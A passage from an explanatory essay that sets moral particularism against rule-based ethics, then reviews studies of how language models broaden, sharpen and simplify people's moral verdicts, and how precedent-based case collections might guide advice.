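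Disputed cases can cause the opposite mistake. People who ask a forum who was at fault tend to have a quarrel that could be seen either way, and nobody asks strangers to judge a promise they kept without difficulty. A rule that fails in half the posts might hold almost everywhere else. Researchers could correct for this by weighting each type of case by how often it occurs in everyday life, but they would need to know how often people break promises for each reason, and the votes don't contain that information.

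Even a random sample can miss the exceptions that matter most. If one lie in a thousand saves somebody from a murderer, a random sample of 59 lies will include no such case about 94 percent of the time. The bound covers only how common exceptions are, not how serious they are, so "Never lie" could pass the test and still be terrible advice for someone with a murderer at the door.

### Dancy: reasons that change sides

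Cutting 32 rules to four depended on assuming that an additional excuse never makes an action worse. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, rejects assumptions of this kind. In its boldest form, particularism holds that there are no defensible moral principles. Dancy thinks a more cautious version is easier to defend, in which some principles may exist but good moral judgement does not depend on them.

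The central claim of *Moral Particularism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a feature can be a reason for an action in one case, no reason in another, and a reason against it in a third. The entry's first example is about belief, not morality. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Reasons for action can change in the same way. If something is illegal, that is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if you want to protest against a law that interferes in private life.

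This goes further than Ross, who thought that a promise always gives you some reason to keep it, even when other reasons outweigh it. Dancy questions this by asking what happens if you promise not to keep your next three promises. He also doubts that kindness always makes an act better. Wiping a torturer's brow is considerate, but the torturer's sweat gives you no reason to wipe it off.

Advance notice, too, can make cancelling worse instead of better. Telling your friend on Thursday that a sudden emergency will keep you away on Friday is worse than saying nothing, because it shows you made the emergency up.

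Dancy then asks what we could observe in one case that would guarantee that a feature works the same way in every other case. A common answer is that a feature matters in a case if it would decide the question were it the only relevant feature. Dancy points out that any feature passes this test, because the only relevant feature is bound to decide the question. He compares the test to measuring a footballer's contribution by imagining the match with nobody else on the field.

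On Dancy's view, Case G shows that notice can matter, so it is worth asking about notice when somebody wants to skip a concert, but it does not show that notice must matter there. Principles extracted from votes would then be a list of things to look for, and they could not serve as instructions however well they scored on past cases.

But general principles may still be possible even if the same consideration counts for an act in one case and against it in another. Richard Holton (2002), in *Principles and Particularisms*, gives the example of a compost heap full of worms. Adding something alkaline helps if the heap is too acidic and harms the worms if it is already too alkaline. A short set of principles still covers the matter, as long as it mentions both the material added and the state of the heap. To reach his conclusion, Dancy must also claim that the list of relevant considerations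 is endless.

A defender of principles could use Dancy's own examples to refine a rule about keeping promises. If a promise gives no reason when its content is immoral, the rule can apply only to promises that are not immoral. If promises made under threat do not count, the rule can exclude those too. Dancy replies that these conditions are not reasons. You visit your friend because you promised to, not because nobody threatened you. The finished rule therefore guarantees that there is a reason somewhere among its conditions. He is right about what explains the duty, but an adviser may not need an explanation. A rule that lists the right conditions leads to the right advice whether or not every condition is a reason.

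The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a different objection, from Selim Berker, about how reasons combine. Berker holds that particularists must deny that any finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. But if no such formula exists, it is unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of an action. You would know that notice counts in favour of missing the dinner without knowing how that affects whether you may miss it.

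Particularism also offers little protection against special pleading. Anyone who wants to stay in tonight can find some difference between this promise and an ordinary one. Dancy accepts that this is a genuine worry. It matters more when the adviser is a chatbot than when it is a friend, because a chatbot usually hears about the situation only from the person who wants the excuse.

### Jackson, Pettit and Smith: no learning without a pattern

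*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) starts with a verdict that changes twice. You learn that someone broke a promise, and judge the act wrong. Then you learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. Later you learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again. Your judgement depends on the facts you have, and a written survey case always leaves some facts out.

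Particularists could take this as a sign that no list of facts is ever complete. Jackson, Pettit and Smith draw the opposite conclusion from how people learn moral words. As Tsu reconstructs their argument, people don't have time to encounter every wrong action, so they learn the word "wrong" from some examples and then apply it to new ones. The best explanation is that wrong actions have something in common besides being wrong, and that learners have picked it up. Otherwise, it would be incredible that people apply the word so consistently.

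The shared pattern may be a list of alternatives. Some games have winners, some need skill and some are just for amusement, and perhaps no single feature belongs to all of them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would still allow a pattern of the form "F₁ or F₂ or F₃". This matters for the four dinner rules because "Someone needed you, or the cause was outside your control, or you gave notice" is a pattern of this kind.

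Tsu collects four replies:

- If the pattern is very complicated, it is unclear how people with limited minds could learn it, and hardly anyone has even tried to write one down.
- People may learn typical examples instead. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, participants were quicker to recognise a robin as a bird than a penguin, which would be surprising if they were checking both against one common pattern.
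- People may learn defaults, such as "birds fly", and drop them when they hear that the bird in question is a penguin.
- The similarity may lie in how a community responds. Tsu's example is an elderly man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. Chinese observers would recognise this as filial piety, but an outsider might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why the word applies.

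Tsu adds that people can use a word consistently for things that differ in nature. For example, they call both jadeite and nephrite "jade", although the two minerals have different structures and chemical compositions. All jade does fit the pattern "either jadeite or nephrite", but a pattern that easy to find doesn't help someone who wants a moral principle. Similarly, "either stealing or killing" covers two kinds of wrong action but doesn't explain what makes a third one wrong.

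These replies weaken the claim that moral judgements must share a common pattern, but they do not show that there is none. Delphi's results give some support to Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Delphi, a program with a finite set of numbers, learned from workers' verdicts and then gave verdicts on new cases that people mostly accepted. This would be hard to explain if the workers' verdicts had no order at all. But Delphi could have learned typical examples or defaults, and its approval of genocide that creates jobs suggests that it had not found the pattern people use.

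If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a rule that fits everyone's considered verdicts exists, and well-chosen cases should bring researchers closer to it. They would still have to find out which of the four dinner rules it resembles, because an argument that some pattern exists does not identify the pattern. The rule might also be a poor one to follow, since a rule can explain success without helping anyone achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success is but is almost no help to someone deciding what to buy, while "Have a diversified portfolio" is a better guide even though it explains less.

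### Holton: rules that hold when nothing else is relevant

Holton tries to keep principles while agreeing with Dancy that any of them can fail. He thinks every true moral verdict follows from the facts and some finite set of true principles. Different verdicts may need different sets, and he denies that one finite list yields them all. He compares this to arithmetic, where Kurt Gödel proved that no finite list of axioms yields every truth, although each truth follows from some set of axioms.

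The difficulty is that in ordinary logic an additional fact can never spoil a valid argument. If "You broke a promise" and "Breaking a promise is wrong" together prove that you acted wrongly, then your parent's stay in hospital changes nothing. Holton's solution is to add a condition that he calls "That's it". Applied to the dinner, the argument becomes:

1. You broke a promise to a friend.
2. If someone breaks a promise to a friend, and that's it, they act wrongly.
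3. That's it.
4. So you acted wrongly.

"That's it" means that no other true principle, together with the facts, supersedes the one in the argument. A principle supersedes another if it applies to a more specific description of the case and leads to an incompatible verdict. In Holton's example, a rule permitting killing in self-defence supersedes a rule against killing. In the hospital case, the argument about the promise remains valid, but its third line is false. The mere possibility of a hospital visit does not make that line false. If nobody was ill, the line may be true, and then the conclusion stands.

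This is a good account of how people use moral rules. A parent who teaches a child not to lie does not list the exceptions, and would probably be impatient if the child applied the rule to a surprise party. The account also gives a clear meaning to the saying that the exception proves the rule, which Holton traces to a legal maxim that naming an exception confirms the rule in all other cases.

Holton defends the condition, which may look like a trick that makes any rule true, by replying that other theories need something similar. If you want to talk to the most influential person at a party, you need to know that your list of guests is complete. Likewise, someone who wants to produce the most happiness has to know that no pleasures or pains would follow beyond those already counted.

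Irrelevant facts create a harder problem. The principle "If something is a killing, and that's it, you should do it" ought to be false. To prove it false, you need a killing for which "that's it" is true. But somebody can always write a more specific principle with the opposite verdict, such as "If something is a killing, and grass is green, and that's it, you should not do it." Since grass is green, this principle always supersedes the bad one, so the bad one is never shown to be false. Holton answers that a real moral principle contains no unnecessary clauses, but he admits that it is not obvious how to work out the details. The dinner survey has the same problem, because nobody can tell from the votes whether need or lack of control is the unnecessary clause.

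"That's it" is also partly circular, because it and superseding are each defined partly in terms of the other. Holton thinks this is harmless and that people have to grasp the two ideas together. Gomes (2007), in *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, argues that the circle is vicious.

Holton accepts the larger limitation for practical advice, which is that his principles can justify a verdict but are a poor way to find one, because nobody knows in advance which principles to start from. After the breakdown, you want to know whether "that's it" is true of your case. It is false if a lack of control excuses a broken promise, and the eight verdicts don't settle whether it does. Holton's condition makes this uncertainty visible without reducing it. That is still better than a rule that hides it, because an adviser who has to check "that's it" has a reason to ask why you are late.

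In a companion paper, Garrett Cullity suggests a way to make the check more manageable. He calls considerations such as "I have promised" and "others are relying on me" presumptive reasons, meaning that they count unless something undermines them. Usually, they are undermined because the promise or the reliance serves a bad purpose. For example, a burglar's reliance on you to drive the getaway car does not count. An adviser could then look for a bad purpose instead of searching for every exception. This works well for promises that nobody should keep. It helps less in the hospital case, where the dinner was innocent but something more important came up.

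### Sentences that leave the exceptions open

Most advisory statements contain neither a list of exceptions nor Holton's condition. Linguists call "Lying is wrong" a generic, a sentence about a kind of thing with no word like "all", "most" or "some". "Tigers have stripes" is another generic, and it is true even though a few tigers are born without stripes.

| Sentence | What would refute it |
|---|---|
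| Every lie is wrong. | One acceptable lie |
| At least 90 percent of lies are wrong. | A random sample with too many acceptable lies |
| Lying is wrong. | No fixed number of acceptable lies |

Generics vary widely in how many exceptions they allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Ravi Thakral, who argues that moral principles are generics and compares "Mosquitoes have wings" with "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus." People accept both, although nearly all mosquitoes have wings and very few carry the virus. "In chess, bishops move diagonally" has no exceptions. Thakral thinks that a moral principle about torturing babies for fun may be like the sentence about bishops, while other principles allow many more exceptions. These sentences all have the same grammar, so a reader has to know the subject matter to tell how many exceptions each one allows.

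Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong under normal or privileged conditions, and that the exceptions are cases where those conditions fail. They fail when a murderer asks where your friend is hiding, and also in a game where deceiving one another is part of the fun. Holton's account fits the murderer case well, because a more urgent principle takes over. In the game, no rival principle has to outweigh honesty, because the usual objection to deception no longer applies. Lance and Little therefore allow for a wider range of exceptions than Holton does, but someone still has to decide which conditions are normal, and a table of votes does not contain that information.

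Generics suit moral teaching because people can learn them before they know the exceptions. They also make overgeneralising hard to detect. Someone who has read about a dozen quarrels can write "Cancelling on a friend is rude" and, if challenged with the hospital case, reply that there are exceptions. Someone who reads only that sentence may take it to cover nearly every cancellation, which the quarrels do not support, even though the writer has said nothing false.

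The same looseness makes a generic hard to score. If a researcher treats "Keep your promises" as a rule about every promise, the hospital case lowers its accuracy. If the researcher treats hospital visits as outside the rule's normal conditions, the case lowers its coverage instead. A researcher who decides this after seeing the votes can protect almost any principle from the evidence by calling each failure abnormal.

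## How language models widen and sharpen what people said

The majority verdicts in the dinner survey fit several rules, so whoever writes the advice has to choose one. When a language model writes it, the model's tendencies affect the choice. Researchers have measured some of these tendencies by comparing a model's output with the text or votes it was based on. A model can drop a qualifier, turn a divided vote into a firm verdict, or mention fewer values than people did.

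In case E, 55 of 100 people excused someone whose boss had ordered overtime. Each of these invented sentences is one step further from that result than the one before it.

| Sentence | What it newly leaves out |
|---|---|
| In a survey of 100 people, 55 found it acceptable to miss a promised dinner without notice because a boss had ordered overtime. | Nothing |
| About 55 percent of people find it acceptable to miss dinner with a friend because of work. | The survey, the promise, the lack of notice and the boss's order |
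| It is acceptable to miss dinner with a friend because of work. | The 45 people who disagreed |
| Work comes before friends. | The dinner, and every value except work |

Someone who follows the last sentence might skip a friend's wedding to finish a report, although the survey had no question about either.

### Dropped qualifiers

The largest study of dropped qualifiers is about science. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries by ten language models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals. They classed a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a word like "many", put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

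One article concluded that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The model left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo, and added a safety claim that was not in the article's conclusion.

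The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained a broad conclusion. For the summaries in the last column, the prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
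| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models' summaries broader. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in a prompt may make such errors more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but did not test this.

The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for a professional digest. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', so shortening a text does not by itself explain the broadening.

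Four older models, given a simple request to summarise the 200 abstracts, turned a description into a recommendation in 19 of 800 summaries and a recommendation into a description in 30. These models often widened a finding but seldom turned it into advice about what someone should do.

All of this concerns science, so applying it to moral advice is an inference. The measure would also work badly on moral rules, since a rule like "Keep your promises" is meant to be broad, and the models in the study had to preserve a text, not generalise from it. But the finding is directly relevant when a model condenses people's explanations before anyone writes a rule. If a participant says "it was fine because her boss insisted", a summary can lose that condition as easily as it can lose a dose or a duration.

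A follow-up suggests that models and people also differ in how broadly they interpret unqualified sentences. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed research conclusions to 432 people and collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The rating scale had five points, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". ChatGPT-5 rated unqualified conclusions 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points broader. Psychologists rated them 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower.

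The researchers then asked people and models for the best way to report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent of people. Most people chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and so did DeepSeek in 56 percent of its answers. In one explanation, ChatGPT-5 wrote that hedging can "dilute the message". A model that drops hedges for clarity could easily shorten "most respondents would excuse you" to "you are excused".

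### Changes in certainty

Qualifiers such as "may" and "suggests" limit how certain a claim is, though not whom it covers. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version sounded more certain. Its judgements matched the average human view better than a typical person's did, although people agreed only weakly with one another.

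Even when models only had to paraphrase a scientific finding, they changed its certainty in 37.5 to 64 percent of cases, depending on the model. Most of them raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Larger models did not reliably do better, for example when rewriting findings in newspaper style.

| Model | Became more certain | Became less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
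| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Exaggeration is common but not universal. GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. Weakening a claim can also mislead. If 97 of 100 people excuse a hospital visit, saying "some people might accept this" badly understates their agreement.

Repeated rewriting matters for moral guidelines because many methods, including the one behind OpenAI's core rubrics, pass people's words through several stages. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40 percent after five. If each round had changed a fifth of the remaining sentences, the total would have reached 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). The later rounds therefore had less effect on average than the first, but together they doubled the total.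 With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

After the researchers told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell only from 50.6 to 40.1 percent. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the average looked balanced despite the remaining errors.

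The two studies also found different effects from reducing randomness. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions when they set models to produce their most predictable text, and they recommend this setting. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting caused more changes in certainty, mostly increases. Someone who wants to keep both the scope and the certainty of people's answers can't rely on that setting and has to compare each draft with its source.

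### From a divided vote to a firm verdict

The Moral Machine, which asked website visitors whom a self-driving car should spare, allows a direct comparison between people's preferences and models' preferences. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) put written versions of its dilemmas to 52 models, which had to choose one of two outcomes in each dilemma. Most models answered 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas. The researchers then calculated the weight of each feature of the dilemmas using the original study's method.

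People gave saving the larger group a weight of about 0.6, meaning they saved it about 80 percent of the time. GPT-4's weight was above 0.9, meaning it saved the larger group more than 95 percent of the time. People's weight for saving women over men was 0.1, a split of 55 to 45 in favor of women, while GPT-4's was 0.4, a split of 70 to 30.

Some preferences were weaker or reversed in the models. The GPT-4o models favoured the young less than people did, with a weight of 0.2 compared with 0.5. Several Claude models favoured people of lower social status and the less fit, while human visitors had favoured the opposite groups. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and updates sometimes brought them closer to people's preferences and sometimes moved them further away. Current models may therefore have different preferences, which may not be closer to the public's.

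The comparison is also slightly unfair to the models, because each visitor to the website made definite choices and the 80–20 split appeared only after researchers pooled them. A single model that always saves the larger group is no more rigid than a person who does. But one chatbot advises millions of people. If it tells every user with an overtime problem to go to work, the 45 percent who think otherwise have no influence on the advice.

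In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had seven older models judge 10,826 quarrels from the Reddit forum behind Scruples. Each model was moderately to highly consistent when it judged the same quarrel again, but the models often disagreed. In one quarrel, a woman refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her sister, who has social anxiety. Two models blamed the narrator, two blamed the sister, two blamed nobody and one blamed both. Across the whole collection, the seven models together came close to the forum's consensus, so asking several models can recover some of the disagreement missing from a single model's answers.

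Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor test of whether its verdict is well founded, because the verdict may still change when the story is told differently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 newer quarrels from the forum. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1 percent of them. But when the researchers retold the same conflicts from a different point of view, its verdict changed in 17.2 percent of cases. The average for the four models was 24.3 percent.

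Some of the firmness also comes from the format of the question. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for one of five verdicts, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2 percent of answers. This fell to 9.2 percent when the models saw the story without instructions to judge it, and about a fifth of their replies to unaltered stories contained no clear verdict. These figures are approximate because another model classified the free replies, and people who checked a sample agreed on the exact category only 66 percent of the time. Still, models will blame the narrator more often when a researcher requires a verdict than when a user just describes what happened.

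### Agreement that falls as people divide

Researchers can also use the forum's disputes to compare people's vote shares directly with those of models. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, each with a verdict and a reason. A model retold each post in neutral language, so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise the forum or side with the narrator. The researchers asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, about 32 on average. They measured the difference between the share of people and the share of model answers that found the conduct acceptable.

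The best single models, from OpenAI, were off by about 25 percentage points on average, while a "council" that pooled several models' answers was off by 22. Agreement was good where at least 90 percent of people gave the same verdict, but where people were almost evenly split, the OpenAI models were off by about 34 points and the council by about 31.

Much of this pattern would appear even if a model always gave the majority verdict. In the dinner survey, such a model would be off by only 3 points on the hospital visit, but by 45 on the overtime and 48 on the unreliable friend. Its average error over the eight cases would be 23 points. The dilemmas of Russo and colleagues are spread evenly between near-even splits and full agreement, so the majority averages about 75 percent and such a model would be off by about 25 points on average. The best single models did no better by this measure.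 They did vary their answers somewhat, since their error on the most divided dilemmas was 34 points, compared with roughly 45 for a model that always gave the majority verdict. But they must have done worse than that model on dilemmas where people agreed more.

A developer who tests a model only on cases with a clear majority would miss most of this error. People also need advice least in those cases, because hardly anyone has to ask whether a parent's emergency excuses a missed dinner.

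### Fewer values

Russo and colleagues then compared the reasons people and models gave. A model extracted 3,783 different expressions of value from what both had written, and the researchers grouped these into 60 values, such as loyalty, privacy and punctuality. People's ten most common values made up 35.2 percent of their mentions of values, while the models' ten most common made up 81.6 percent of theirs. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

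The models and people shared nine of their ten most common values, but the models repeated the common values and rarely used the others. People more often mentioned values such as inclusivity, communication, child welfare and convenience. Convenience belongs in a faithful report of people's reasons but may not deserve a place in the advice.

In the overtime case, some respondents might think of the boss's authority, and others of the rent, the friend's wasted evening or the missing phone call. If a model reduces all this to "responsibility", the next model may write that responsibilities at work come first. The missing phone call would have supported a more useful rule, which is to tell your friend as soon as you know about the overtime.

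Summaries can similarly lose unusual opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Participants said whether they considered their view a minority one. Every model tested represented minority opinions less well in its summaries than other opinions. A short summary has to omit something, and the rarest opinions are a natural choice, but for someone drafting moral rules, a rare opinion may be the only one that mentions an exception.

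### Sampling values to restore disagreement

To bring back the missing disagreement, Russo and colleagues developed Dynamic Moral Profiling, which gives a model a different set of values each time it judges a dilemma. It works in five steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons across the whole collection. Call these frequencies G₀.
2. For each topic t, fit a separate set of frequencies Gₜ, using the assumption Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). This lets a topic depart from the overall frequencies, and a larger α keeps it closer to them. The researchers used α = 10.
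3. For each human judgement on a dilemma, draw a profile from the frequencies for its topic. A profile might contain three values with weights that add up to 1.
4. Tell the model to judge the dilemma by that profile and explain its verdict.
5. Pool the verdicts and compare them with people's.

For the overtime case, one invented profile might give responsibility a weight of 0.5, stability 0.3 and respect 0.2. A model that follows it would probably excuse you. Another might give friendship 0.5, communication 0.3 and respect for time 0.2, and lead the model to blame you for leaving your friend waiting. Across a hundred profiles, the verdicts might divide much as the respondents' did. The profiles show which values people tend to mention on that topic, not how they voted on the case.

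The method reduced the average difference from 22 points for the council to 8, which Russo and colleagues report as an improvement of 64.3 percent. On the most divided dilemmas, the difference fell from 31 points to 5. On 300 dilemmas that the researchers had not used to build the list of values, it fell from 24 points to 11, an improvement of 54.2 percent. This result better indicates how the method would work on new cases from the same forum. The share of the models' mentions that went to the ten most common values also fell, from 81.6 to 51.3 percent.

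The detailed list of values seems to matter, because agreement did not improve when the researchers built profiles from six broad moral categories, such as care and loyalty. But even when the model's votes split in the same proportions as people's, its answers may vary for different reasons. For example, two people may both value friendship and still judge the overtime differently, because one assumes that you would have lost your job if you had refused.

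The method also produces many verdicts, but a user usually reads one reply, so Russo and colleagues made a version that merges several profiles into a single answer. They asked 100 people to compare its answers with ordinary ones. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the merged answers 0.35 points higher for reflecting several reasonable perspectives, but preferred them only 51.6 percent of the time. A company that trains its chatbot on users' preferences would therefore have only a weak incentive to include the additional perspectives.

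### Rules and their exceptions

A rule that has lost its qualifiers could still lead to good advice if the model applying it recognises the exceptions. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test of this ability, which compares people's and language models' answers about when it is acceptable to break a familiar rule, such as the rule against cutting in line. Models did better when a prompt first led them through questions about the purpose of the rule and who would gain or lose if someone broke it. In the dinner example, those questions would point the model to the waiting friend, whom the rule "Work comes before friends" leaves out.

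*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested how broadly five models read written rules by having them judge whether replies complied with rules from a constitution for AI. Most tended to read the rules broadly by default. For a rule to "support and encourage life, liberty, and personal security", broad readings dominated entirely. For a rule requiring replies to be ethical and avoid racism, sexism and other harm, most models favoured a narrower reading. The default therefore depends on the rule as well as the model, so a developer can't correct it with one general instruction to read rules narrowly.

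A broad reading can also enlarge an exception. Take the rule "Keep a promise to a friend unless somebody urgently needs you." If a model reads "promise" broadly, the rule covers a vague "see you around eight". If it reads "urgently needs you" broadly, the exception covers a boss who orders overtime and perhaps a colleague who wants help with a slide. The first reading makes the rule stricter than the respondents were, and the second makes it more lenient.

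## Guiding by decided cases instead of general rules

An adviser who worries that a rule would be too broad can rely on decided cases instead. For each new situation, the adviser finds the most similar cases and follows their verdicts. Judges in common-law countries reason this way from past decisions, or precedents. Even a particularist like Dancy, who doubts that good moral judgement depends on principles, could use decided cases as a guide.

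Suppose that on the evening of the promised dinner a neighbour asks for help moving a sofa. You help, miss the dinner and give your friend no notice. Nobody in the survey judged this case, so an adviser would proceed in four steps:

1. Describe the new case.
2. Retrieve the decided cases that are most similar to it.
3. Select the ones that count as precedents, and set aside those that differ in some important way.
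4. State the likeness that justifies giving the new case the same verdict.

How a case is described affects how it is decided. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that whoever writes up a moral case keeps only the details with obvious moral importance and chooses loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save". The same evening can be described as "You helped a neighbour who needed you" or "You moved furniture instead of going to dinner", and the two descriptions suggest different precedents.

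### Is the sofa closer to A or to D?

In case A, you took up a better invitation, and 8 of 100 people found this acceptable. In case D, you gave a stranger first aid, and 95 found this acceptable. An adviser could compare the sofa case with each of these, feature by feature.

| Question | A: better invitation | D: first aid | The sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it help someone else? | No | Yes | Yes |
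| Do you do it for your own pleasure? | Yes | No | No |
| Would refusing cause serious harm? | No | Yes | No |

The sofa matches D on two questions and A on one, but this count depends on how the adviser divides up the features. The first two questions are almost the same. If the adviser splits the third into whether anyone is in danger, whether a day's delay would hurt anyone and whether you could decently have refused, the sofa matches A on three questions and D on two.

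Using the vote shares doesn't remove the difficulty. If D gets a weight w for its likeness to the sofa and A gets the rest, the estimated share of people who would excuse you is

95w + 8(1 − w) = 8 + 87w.

This passes 50 percent when w passes 0.48, so a slight change in the measured likeness reverses the majority verdict.

A is the better precedent because the sofa could have waited, unlike the injured stranger. Respondents excused both emergencies almost unanimously, which suggests that they judged by urgency. The adviser can then explain that, as with the better invitation, the person asking could have put their friend first without serious harm to anyone. If the neighbour had to leave the flat that night and had nobody else to ask, the sofa case would be closer to D. The adviser should therefore ask about this before giving a verdict.

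### Past decisions against written guidelines

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) compared a procedure of this kind, which they first circulated in 2023, with the usual method of giving the decision-maker written guidelines. One task was to decide whether to remove comments in three Reddit communities, and the right answer was what each community's moderators had done. The other was to rate how toxic social media posts are from 1 to 5, and the right answer was the average rating from a particular group.

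For each new item, a program retrieved the 15 past items closest in meaning. It compared meanings by converting texts into numbers, as Inverse Constitutional AI does to group its rules. A person or a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) then marked each of these items as a precedent or as not applicable. The final decision was the most common verdict among the precedents. The table gives the gain in accuracy over written guidelines, in percentage points.

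| Whose decisions to match | People deciding | GPT-4 Turbo deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters who had seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity raters who had been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Moderators of a coronavirus forum | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderators of a games forum | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderators of the forum behind Scruples | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

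These gains are large, though some of the samples were small. For example, the users recruited to judge comments from the coronavirus forum covered only one batch of ten. The one community devoted to moral disputes showed no significant gain, and even there the task was to moderate comments rather than decide who was at fault. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents had less to clarify in that community because its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments.

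The gains also depended on making the precedents binding. Participants also gave their own final decision after seeing the same past items, which they did not have to follow. In the four groups with significant gains, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions from guidelines. On the quarrels forum the pattern reversed, and free decisions beat guidelines by 20 points. Binding precedents seem to work mainly by stopping people from substituting their own view for the group's. That is useful for a moderator who has to apply a community's standards. When used for moral advice, however, the procedure repeats the group's mistakes along with its insights, because it treats past verdicts as correct.

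Another weakness is how the program breaks ties. If the selected precedents divide equally, it follows the one whose text is closest to the new item, so an adviser that selected both A and D for the sofa would decide by text similarity alone. The program does the same when the decision-maker rejects all 15 past items, so it never answers that no precedent applies. A moral adviser needs to be able to give that answer, because any collection will lack a close match for some situations.

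### Building a collection of cases

Precedents can guide a new decision only if the collection includes similar cases. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to fill gaps in the collection, using legal questions that people might ask a chatbot as their example. They started with 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed what kind of reply would suit each question, from a refusal to a detailed answer, and which facts would change their minds.

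One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data and wants a legal strategy. The experts wanted to know where the company operates, whether any users are minors, what data it collects, what its terms of service say and whether its advertisers collect data too. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the question that vary one of these facts at a time. For example, the advertisers collect nothing in one version, collect data but keep it to themselves in another, and share it with the company in a third. Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of reply would be, and can correct the new versions.

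Varying one fact at a time would also produce cases the dinner survey lacks, such as the breakdown and the flood, which could distinguish the need rule from the control rule. Feng and colleagues describe the process and some of its output, but they do not test whether a model with such a collection of cases gives better advice.

Later projects have used cases to help people write rules. In *PolicyCraft* (2024), students who drafted policies with the help of concrete cases agreed more, and supported the resulting policies more strongly, than students who used a version without that help. *Botender* (2025) has a model generate cases that expose disagreements about how a community's chatbot should behave. In both projects, people still adopt a general text, but they first see some of the cases it covers.

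### Agreeing on a verdict without agreeing why

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) offers a theory for this approach by comparing language models with judges. A judge extends past decisions to a new dispute, much as a model extends patterns in its training data to a new request. These decisions or patterns often allow more than one answer, and the people affected want some assurance about which one they will get. Caputo, who has since begun working with the researchers behind the case repositories, draws on two legal theorists who disagree about where that assurance comes from.

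Cass Sunstein argues that people who will never agree on a moral theory can often agree on a verdict in a particular case and a narrow reason for it, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Suppose you miss dinner with a friend because you stopped to give an injured stranger first aid. Three people might all excuse you, one because of the total good done, another because of a duty to rescue, and the third because your friend would have wanted you to help. They can all accept "An injured stranger comes before a dinner" without agreeing on why. This is an advantage for an adviser who serves people of many faiths and philosophies, since a general principle would force those people to argue about what divides them.

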